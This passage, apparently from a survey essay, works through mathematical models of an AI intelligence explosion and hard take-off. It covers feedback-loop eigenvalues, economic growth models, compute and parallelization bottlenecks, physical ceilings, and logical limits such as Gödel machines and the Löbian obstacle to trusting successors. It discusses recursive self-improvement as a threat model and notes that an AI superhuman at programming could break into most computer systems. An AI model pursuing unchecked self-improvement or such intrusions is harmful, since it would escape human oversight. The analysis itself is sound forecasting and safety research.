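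The number 1.1 is an eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular combination of changes, in this case equal improvements in both stocks. The other eigenvalue, 0.3, applies to a change that raises one stock and lowers the other by the same percentage. A stock that gets ahead grows more slowly until the other catches up, so growth accelerates in the long run if the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

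Simply adding up the loops gives the wrong answer here. Software's direct loop has a strength of 0.7, and the path from software to chips and back has a strength of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of only 0.86. This sum leaves out that better chips also speed up further chip improvements, with a strength of 0.7. Including that effect multiplies the strength of the path through chips by 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …, or 3.33. This raises the path's strength to 0.53 and the total to 1.23, which is above 1.

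Growth accelerates only if software and chips each speed up research on the other. If the off-diagonal entries are b and c, the largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + √(bc). Entries of 0.8 and 0.2 give 1.1, the same as two entries of 0.4. But if better software speeds up chip design and better chips don't speed up software research, one entry is zero, the eigenvalue falls to 0.7 and growth no longer accelerates.

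Coupling greatly shortens the crossing time, though not enough for a hard take-off in this example. If the first doubling takes a year, the coupled system rises a thousandfold in 7.5 years and reaches its asymptote after 15. Software that starts at the same pace with fixed chips takes 35 years to rise a thousandfold.

### Output that pays for research

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to a model with five accumulating stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. They assume that the last four accumulate in proportion to economic output. The condition then reduces to a sum of three terms, which must exceed 1:

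- The core loop counts for its strength divided by 1 minus the strength of the direct loop, as before.
- The training loop, in which output pays for training computers and generates data, counts for the elasticity of output to capability times the combined elasticity of capability to these two inputs.
- The research loop, in which output pays for computers that run experiments and AI researchers, counts for the product of three elasticities (capability to efficiency, output to capability, and improvements to this computing power), again divided by 1 minus the strength of the direct loop.

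Suppose the core loop contributes 0.5, the training loop 0.3 and the research loop 0.25. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates, although each term alone is far below 1. If AI capability had no effect on output, the last two terms would be zero and progress would slow.

If the training loop's term exceeded 1, capability could accelerate even if nobody found a better algorithm, because richer customers would buy more AI and developers would buy more computers. The speed at which people can build factories and power stations would limit this acceleration, so it is a less likely route to a crossing that takes weeks.

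### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues' best-known result comes from what they call a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

Six years is the time to the asymptote, not a crossing time. AI does all software research from the start, so one could treat the start as human level. On a power-law curve with an asymptote six years away, a thousandfold rise from the start takes three years if p is 1.1 and almost six years if p is 2. Both exceed a six-month limit. Ord's theorem about generation times raises a further problem, because the asymptote requires the delays in the loops to shrink towards zero, and some of the loops in this model pass through chip factories.

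In the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe in their column, whether growth is explosive depends on the share of income that goes to labour, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. They took the returns to research from earlier studies of several industries and of language models. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of 13 per cent is enough for explosive growth.

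This threshold is surprisingly low because automation strengthens many feedback loops at once, including the one in which output pays for more computers. Returns have diminished much less in chip research than in other sectors, so automating a chip research task contributes far more to an explosion than automating a task in the production of final goods.

The effect of automation increases sharply near the threshold. In the paper's model, automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles long-run growth, and automating another 5 percentage points makes it explosive. Jones's equation behaves similarly. In an example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, computing power is fixed and the human research staff grows by 10 per cent a year. Efficiency then grows by 20 per cent a year with no automation, 30 per cent when AI does a quarter of the tasks, 60 per cent when it does two-fifths, and 110 per cent when it does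 45 per cent. When AI does half the tasks, steady growth is no longer possible. Slow progress at a low level of automation is therefore weak evidence that a somewhat higher level would be safe.

Just above the threshold, output might take many decades to become infinite, so a result such as "13 per cent is enough" is little evidence of whether a take-off would be hard. The six-year result depends on much more automation than the minimum in one sector, software.

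The Cobb–Douglas form is the assumption that most favours an explosion, because it prevents the tasks that only people can do from holding back everything else. If those tasks do hold back output, each additional AI worker adds less and less, and the growth that comes from AI trails off. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible even then, if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The condition for explosive growth then concerns how fast the number of tasks AI can do rises rather than how many it can do now, and that rate is much harder to know in advance. Davidson and colleagues describe their results as showing what is possible.

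### Several laboratories

Feedback loops can also run between organisations. Laboratories can learn from one another by reading each other's papers, using the same software, hiring each other's staff or buying access to each other's models. Burtsev uses a matrix to extend his threshold R, which compares the feedback from AI with the growing difficulty of research, to several such laboratories. Each entry is the gain that one laboratory receives from an advance at another, or at itself, divided by the rate at which the receiving laboratory's research gets harder. If delays are ignored, small advances grow when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

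Three laboratories might each have an R of 0.6 on their own and gain another 0.25 from advances at each of the other two. In isolation, a small advance at any of them would fade. If all three make equal advances at the same time, each gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times its own advance, so the advances grow. If greater secrecy reduced each gain of 0.25 to 0.1, the total would drop to 0.8 and the advances would fade.

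Someone who measured only each laboratory's internal loop would get 0.6 for all three and miss the acceleration. Such a take-off also would not be local in Yudkowsky's sense, because a laboratory working alone would lose the acceleration. However, as in Burtsev's model of one laboratory, an eigenvalue above 1 shows only that small advances grow at present, and they may stop growing as research gets harder.

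### Whether economic models fit a laboratory

Jones designed his equation for a whole economy over many decades, and it may not describe a company with a few thousand researchers over a few months. One difficulty is that it counts all research labour in the same units. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

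The number of researchers is also far outside past experience. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard growth models, every doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. It calls this extrapolation implausible, because researchers can work in parallel only if they can divide the work into separate useful tasks and combine the results.

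If λ stays at 0.6 and AI increases the research workforce 8,192-fold, which is 13 doublings, progress becomes 223 times as fast. If λ starts at 0.6 but each doubling helps 10 per cent less than the one before, the same increase makes progress only 22 times as fast, and no number of researchers can make it more than 64 times as fast. The efficiency loop can't produce an asymptote in that case, because more copies of the AI eventually add almost nothing. Epoch AI still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

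Cunningham and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their condition depends only on elasticities, so it can be applied without knowing the full equation that turns people, AI and computers into better algorithms. A laboratory could in principle measure the elasticities in its own work. The economic loops can also apply to a single company, with its revenue in place of national output. As AI improves, the company earns more and buys more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues say is self-evidently happening already. A company could therefore accelerate well before AI had a noticeable effect on national output.

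This answer is most reliable for the present, because a crossing time depends on elasticities at levels of capability that no laboratory has reached. The company-level interpretation also assumes that the company can buy more chips without raising their price much, which becomes less realistic as the company grows.

Tadepalli responds with a model of the laboratory in which better technology increases both the amount of AI labour that each unit of computing power supplies and the share of research tasks that AI can do. Running more copies of a weak AI therefore doesn't help with tasks that it can't do.

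Each effect has its own returns to research, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The returns on AI labour are λη/β, where η is the percentage by which AI labour per unit of computing power rises when technology improves by 1 per cent. If η is 1, this reduces to λ/β. The second figure measures how quickly research loosens the limit set by tasks that only people can do. If the two figures are 2 and 0.9, growth eventually slows because the second is below 1.

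In this model, an explosion requires both more AI labour and wider AI abilities. If only the labour grows, people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and if only the abilities widen, the same computers have to cover more tasks with less computing power for each. Full automation is again unnecessary, because an explosion is possible if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero fast enough, even though it never reaches zero. The model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, so it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would stop the explosion.

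## Bottlenecks and ceilings

A company that replaces its researchers with a million AI systems still has to test their ideas, and testing takes computing power. If it can't run more experiments, most of the AI systems may have little useful to do. Experiments would then be a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits the process because other inputs can't replace it. A ceiling is a level of capability that AI can't pass, however many researchers and computers work on improving it.

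### Substitution between labour and experiments

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let L be research labour, from people or AI, and let E be the supply of experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weights, research effort is

F = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of experiments, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of experiments to labour by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

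When σ is ½, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 2EL/(E + L). If E stays at 1, doubling labour raises research effort by a third, and ten times as much labour raises it by 82 per cent. Even unlimited labour can only double it. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
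| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Research effort has an upper limit if and only if σ is below 1, and with equal weights that limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.9 the limit is so high that a hundredfold increase in labour has nearly the same effect as when σ is 1. The crossing time therefore depends more on how far σ is below 1 than on whether it is below 1.

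The weights matter too. Suppose that 90 per cent of the time in a research project is spent on work that AI can speed up and 10 per cent on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part s times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/s of its original time. It finishes about 9.2 times as fast when s is 100, and always less than ten times as fast, however large s is. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, and it is the CES formula with σ = ½ and weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

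Limiting the speed-up to tenfold can prevent a hard take-off. A crossing that would take more than five years at the old pace still takes more than six months at ten times that pace. But a crossing that would take three years at the old pace could happen in under four months within the same limit.

Forethought uses the borderline case, σ = 1, in its model of technological progress in general. It gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. With this exponent and fixed physical inputs, a hundredfold rise in cognitive labour raises research effort 25-fold. A single year's spending share is compatible with any value of σ, so it supplies the exponent if σ is 1 but isn't evidence that σ is 1.

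### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put CES research effort into Jones's equation, with the stock of computers fixed and AI able to do everything a human researcher does. The condition for explosive growth then depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when λ exceeds β, the usual threshold for acceleration.
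- If σ is 1, λ times labour's exponent must exceed β. With an exponent of ½, the returns to research have to exceed 2 instead of 1.
- If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

They estimated σ from how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and come from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company greatly increases its computing power per employee when the relative price falls, σ is high.

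Their baseline specification measures E by the computing power available for research. The estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and computing power appear to be strong substitutes.

The other specification measures E by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its leading models. Training runs grew so much over the period that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power became much cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they get extra experiments.

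The data cannot show which specification is right, and they are weak for both. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, at every company and in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10 per cent.

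The estimates would be biased if the ratio changed over time, but not if it were constant at a different value from the one assumed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption is especially damaging to the second specification, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments constant. The estimate of how companies adjust this number therefore comes from data in which it never changes.

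They also repeated the analysis with different samples and prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, however, the baseline estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89. This might make little difference in practice, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still let unlimited labour raise research effort around 300-fold.

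### Progress that pays off only at scale

The two specifications differ on whether researchers can learn from small experiments how a change will affect a large model. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-scale experiment needs.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues estimated in a 2025 paper that better pre-training algorithms improved efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. Over five years, these rates would compound to 8-fold and 98-fold, so someone who tested the algorithms only on small models would have seen less than a tenth of the improvement.

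Returns to research estimated from frontier models may be too high for a company that can't add computers, even if its AI researchers can predict large-scale results perfectly. A software-only explosion takes place on a fixed stock of computers, whereas past gains at the frontier came while training runs were growing, and some of them depended on that growth. This is weaker evidence against an explosion if developers chose algorithms that suited larger computers because they expected to have them. AI researchers with fixed hardware would look for different improvements, and nobody knows how many remain.

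### Limits on parallel research

Adding AI researchers helps only if they can work in parallel, and the usual growth model doesn't limit how many can. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

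In his model, two quantities limit research, and the scarcer one determines how much useful work gets done. One is the supply of researchers and equipment, as in the usual model. The other is "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages a team of AI agents is an example.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, training runs and experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each experiment. Second, a million AI researchers need a million different useful things to do. Copies of one AI can share code and results without years of education, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.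 But copies of current AIs also share biases, and he adds that the number would still be limited after a large jump.

A company also cannot avoid the problem by trying every setting of a model's parameters at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising. Past growth in efficiency and research effort therefore isn't enough to tell us whether an explosion will follow.

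Trammell doesn't estimate the delay and says the parameter behind it has barely been studied, but Jones's equation gives an idea of how long it could be. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.3, with AI labour proportional to efficiency, A. Suppose that the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel rises as A^m, and that this is a tighter limit than the supply of AI labour whenever m is below 1. The growth exponent is then p = 1 + λm − β. In the following table, the first doubling of efficiency always takes a year.

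| m | Growth exponent p | Thousandfold rise | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 4.7 years | after 5.3 years |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 6.5 years | after 10.1 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | none |

The limit on parallel work adds two to five years to the time the thousandfold rise takes. Trammell suggests measuring the real limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

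### Growth spurts and narrow progress

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could do with a training process that has two necessary steps. The computing costs of the steps add up, and efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose that A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, which makes A equal to 1, and that AI improves only A₂. When A₂ has risen tenfold to 20, A is 1.8, and even an infinite A₂ would raise A only to 2. A 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent at first, but by only 0.09 per cent once A₂ is 20, because the second step then accounts for 9 per cent of the cost.

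Under this model, progress can accelerate and then stall, a pattern the paper calls a growth spurt. The stall comes early in the example because the step that AI improves accounts for only half of the original cost. If that step accounted for 99.9 per cent, A could rise almost a thousandfold before the other step stopped it. A growth spurt can therefore be large enough for a hard take-off.

Spurts also end when a component approaches its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model use a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, for example, improving them can at most double the chip's output. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

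Ease of checking could also explain why the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms might pull ahead of broad ones. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. AI might surpass people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of suitable data holds it back elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this faster progress might include much of mathematics and programming and eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

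An acceleration of this kind isn't by itself a hard take-off if the upper level requires far superhuman ability across most kinds of thinking. It could still be dangerous, since an AI that is superhuman only at programming might be able to break into most computer systems.

### When automation reaches the bottleneck

One reply is that AI would also work on the bottleneck. Once A₂ is very high, further improvements to it are almost worthless, so a developer would assign its AI researchers to A₁ instead. If they can improve A₁ as quickly as they improved A₂, the stall ends.

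The reply works only if AI can relieve the bottleneck fast enough. When inputs are complements, research effort eventually grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. If this input grows as A^m, the calculation is the same as for parallel research, and growth accelerates when λm exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, each doubling of efficiency has to increase the scarcest input by more than 41 per cent for growth to accelerate. If AI can't increase that input at all, m is zero and growth slows.

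Tadepalli works out this condition for research tasks that only people can do. Let h be the share of such tasks, and let σ now be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With unlimited AI labour, research effort can reach at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the same people could achieve alone. Tadepalli calibrates the model with σ = 0.61, a value included in the next table.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Maximum effort if σ is 0 | Maximum effort if σ is 0.61 |
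|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 134,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and automating 90 per cent of them limits the speed-up to tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.61, extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage of work on the others, so the limit is much higher.

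Suppose that better technology shrinks the human-only share as h = A^(−μ). The maximum effort then grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the bottleneck moves fast enough if

λμ > (1 − σ)β.

With the same λ and β, each doubling of A has to remove at least 13 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks if σ is 0.61, and at least 29 per cent if σ is 0. The separate condition on the amount of AI labour must also hold.

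Tadepalli divides the left side of the inequality by the right and estimates the ratio at 3.45, above the threshold of 1. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so the evidence doesn't rule out that human-only tasks would stop an explosion.

Experiments are a harder case because they need computing power, which AI can't create just by thinking. But AI might design experiments that reveal more, or get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time improvement in prediction doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting.

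A hard take-off must also happen within a time limit. Better experiments might relieve a bottleneck within weeks, but a crossing that needs chips from new factories will miss a six-month limit, even if the feedback is strong enough to produce an explosion eventually.

### Near and distant ceilings

A simple way to add a ceiling M to a growth law is to multiply it by 1 − A/M. The exponential law becomes

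dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M),

which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. Growth is almost exponential while A is far below M and slows as A approaches it. Suppose that A starts at 1 and would double every week without a ceiling.

| Ceiling M | Time for A to rise from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| none | 10 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 10 weeks (15 minutes longer) |
| 2,000 | 11 weeks |
| 1,100 | 13.4 weeks |
| 1,001 | 20 weeks |
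| 900 | never |

Every ceiling in the table rules out infinite capability, but only the last one prevents a hard take-off with a six-month limit. To prevent one, a ceiling has to be below the upper level or extremely close to it. Anyone who argues from physical limits that a hard take-off is impossible therefore has to show that growth ends before AI becomes far superhuman.

Logistic damping is mild until capability A gets close to its ceiling M, but other kinds of ceiling take effect much sooner. In Burtsev's simulations, the ease of further progress falls with the square of the remaining distance to the ceiling. His threshold R compares the feedback from AI with the growing difficulty of research. If the feedback stays finite, R must drop below 1 before capability reaches the ceiling, so self-amplification always ends, though possibly too late to matter.

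All his simulations have the same ceiling, at 1 on his capability scale. When the crossing takes 12 years, R falls below 1 at a capability of about 0.30, before AGI. When it takes 2.7 years, R falls below 1 at 0.67, partway through the crossing. In the fastest case, where the crossing takes 0.45 years, R stays above 1 until capability reaches 0.87, so the system is already superintelligent when amplification stops.

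A new architecture or scientific idea could raise Burtsev's ceiling, and AI might then go through several bursts of growth separated by slow periods.

Burtsev also considers a physical limit that rises with time. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows by 28 per cent a year. If the computing power available when AGI arrives is eight times what AGI needs, hardware doesn't delay the 12-year crossing to superintelligence. If it is only twice what AGI needs, the crossing takes almost 16 years. For a six-month crossing, the computing power available at the start would have to be about 88 times what AGI needs. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a hard take-off is more plausible if developers build far more hardware than the first AGI turns out to need.

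### How far away the physical limits are

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each feedback loop could go before reaching physical limits. They measure this distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective computing power, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement | Basis of the estimate |
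|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, 7 beyond it |
| Chip technology | about 6 | the minimum energy needed to erase information |
| Chip production | about 5 | energy captured on Earth |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | all the energy the sun emits |

The software figure assumes that training the first AI at the top human level takes 10²⁹ calculations, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. The human brain therefore shows that the first five orders of magnitude of improvement in training efficiency are possible. The other seven are much more speculative, and the paper describes their uncertainty as very wide.

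By one estimate, a thousandfold rise in effective computing power has recently brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship held, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude from software alone would allow four such jumps. Effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate the four jumps would take 12 years.

A more distant limit also leaves more time for progress to accelerate, so the top speed can be higher. Davidson and colleagues think effective computing power could conceivably end up doubling every day, since developers can deploy and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. At that speed, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 40 days. But they consider a take-off of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take time to train.

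They find it plausible that a software explosion could slow down after three orders of magnitude or continue for six or more. If far superhuman AI requires six orders of magnitude beyond human level, a slowdown after three would prevent a hard take-off from software alone. A limit at twelve orders of magnitude would not prevent one, so the physical estimates don't settle whether software alone could produce a hard take-off.

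### A test based on power and bandwidth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, claim to offer measurable conditions for ruling out a singularity. They propose that operators check these conditions with records of electrical power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. Their central assumption is that capability, I, obeys

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

Here Φ(I) describes how current capability affects the speed of improvement, and φ(t) is the highest rate of learning the hardware can support. Power, memory bandwidth and input–output bandwidth each limit this rate, and φ(t) is the lowest of the three limits.

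The power limit comes from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A facility with limited power can therefore erase only a limited number of bits per second. The paper multiplies this rate by the most capability a system can gain per bit.

Its theorem shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time if two conditions hold. The total of φ over any finite period must be finite, which is true if power and bandwidth have upper limits, and the integral of 1/Φ(I) up to infinite capability must be infinite. Rearranging the inequality gives dI/Φ(I) ≤ φ dt, and both sides can then be integrated. If I reached infinity by some date, the left side would be infinite and the right side finite, which contradicts the inequality.

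The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on the second condition, which restates the blow-up condition. If Φ(I) is I², a facility with constant power can follow dI/dt = φI², whose solution becomes infinite in finite time. Limits on power and bandwidth therefore rule out a singularity only if someone has already shown that the feedback from capability is weak enough, for instance that Φ grows at most linearly with I.

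The paper also assumes a fixed maximum for the capability gained per bit but gives no value for it. Better learning algorithms gain more from each bit, so this assumption limits the kind of progress that would drive a software explosion. Even if the maximum were known, Landauer's principle would give a very loose limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could improve about a millionfold before coming close to the Landauer limit.

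The proposed measure of capability, I, also has problems. The paper calculates it from the ratio between a model's error on a set of benchmarks and the lowest error possible. As the model's error approaches that minimum, I approaches a maximum. If the estimate of the lowest error is right, nothing the AI does can make I infinite.

One of the tests estimates the percentage by which dI/dt rises when I rises by 1 per cent, and a value above 1 counts as a warning. Adding a constant to I changes this value, although the paper says it makes no difference. Under dI/dt = I, the value is always 1. Adding 9 to every score raises it to 10 at the point where I was originally 1, so ordinary exponential growth would look like a dangerous acceleration.

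A process can also satisfy the theorem and still be a hard take-off, as the exponential that doubles every week does.

The same inequality can be used to limit the crossing time instead. If φ never exceeds a maximum φ_max, then

crossing time ≥ (1/φ_max) × ∫ dI/Φ(I), taken from A₁ to A₂.

This holds even when Φ(I) is I², and halving φ_max doubles the minimum time. A strict enough limit on power or bandwidth could therefore guarantee that a crossing takes longer than six months. To set that limit, a regulator would need to know Φ between the two levels and the maximum capability gained per bit, but nobody has measured either.

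## Limits from logic, computation and information

Theorems of logic, information theory and computer science apply to every computer, including those that nobody has built yet, and unlike limits on power, chips and experiments, they do not depend on measured quantities. If one of them set a minimum time for getting from human-level to far superhuman AI, it could rule out a hard take-off without any forecasting. Several theorems look like candidates, but each needs a further step to connect it to AI research, and another to turn a limit on what a system can do into a minimum time for that transition.

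### A machine that proves its own improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change helps. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine* presents the design as, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion.

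The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. The searcher generates possible rewrites of that code together with proofs about them. When it proves that making a rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also replace the searcher.

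Schmidhuber proved that such a rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than waiting therefore takes those later rewrites into account.

The result is only as reliable as the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a machine of this kind has to assume prior probabilities for different environments. Because these priors are arbitrary, the machine's proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

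The theorem also does not specify when the first rewrite would happen. Schmidhuber's proof searcher is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the best method of finding a proof is a program of 100 instructions chosen from a list of 50, the factor is 50^100, or about 10^170. Even if that program needed only one step, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could search for 10^144 years and still meet the guarantee. The machine can remove such delays by rewriting its searcher, but it must first find a proof that the rewrite helps. Its design shows that unlimited self-rewriting is logically coherent, but does not establish how fast it would be.

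Gödel's incompleteness theorem seems to limit a Gödel machine, which must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with an improvement of unprovable value either. This underrates people, who adopt many changes because they work in tests. The theorem also shows only that some true statements lack proofs, so nearly all the important improvements may still be provable.

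Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as always answering a certain kind of question correctly. An AI therefore can't have a perfect method of rating all possible successors, but it doesn't need one, because it can discard every design it fails to rate and choose among the rest. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

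### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another difficulty arises when a machine has to trust its successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, after a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let P be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P itself. T can therefore vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it can already prove the statement. The argument has five steps:

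1. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S. Combining this with the content of S, it proves P. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 2, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves S, then P".
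4. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can verify its own proof of S, so it proves "T proves S". With step 3, it follows that T proves P.

Suppose that an agent acts only when the system T proves that the action will achieve its goal. The agent considers building a more capable successor that also uses T and follows the same rule. It knows that if the successor takes an action, T proves that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, it needs to know that the action achieves the goal. This requires the implication "if T proves that this action achieves the goal, then the action achieves the goal". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for actions that it can already prove to be successful.

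The first agent would therefore have to check the successor's actions one by one in advance, which removes most of the reason for building a more intelligent successor. The first agent can't avoid this by adopting a general rule that whatever T proves is true, because applying that rule to the statement 0 = 1 would let T prove that 0 = 1.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in most models of agency in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent for the same reason when agents can reason about themselves. It offers two logics that avoid the problem.

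An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. If every agent builds such a successor, each generation reasons in a weaker system than the last. This weakening doesn't rule out a hard take-off, because a take-off needs only finitely many generations. In Chalmers's example, intelligence rises a hundredfold after 49 generations, and an initial system can be strong enough to allow 49 successively weaker ones.

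*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post, calls the existing solutions unsatisfactory but accepts that they overcome the obstacle as originally posed.

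The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. In one theorem, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. If only its outward behaviour affects its utility, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and call this one "not very satisfying", because a real agent can't work out its whole policy in one calculation. The theorem concerns whether an agent would keep its present properties, and it leaves out the main reason for self-improvement, which is to make better decisions with limited computing power.

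Researchers study the Löbian obstacle because they want guarantees of safety. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The title refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who held that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. A developer who insists on a proof that each successor is trustworthy may have to wait a long time, but can avoid that delay by relying on tests instead. The obstacle can therefore make a safe take-off harder to guarantee without slowing a hard take-off.

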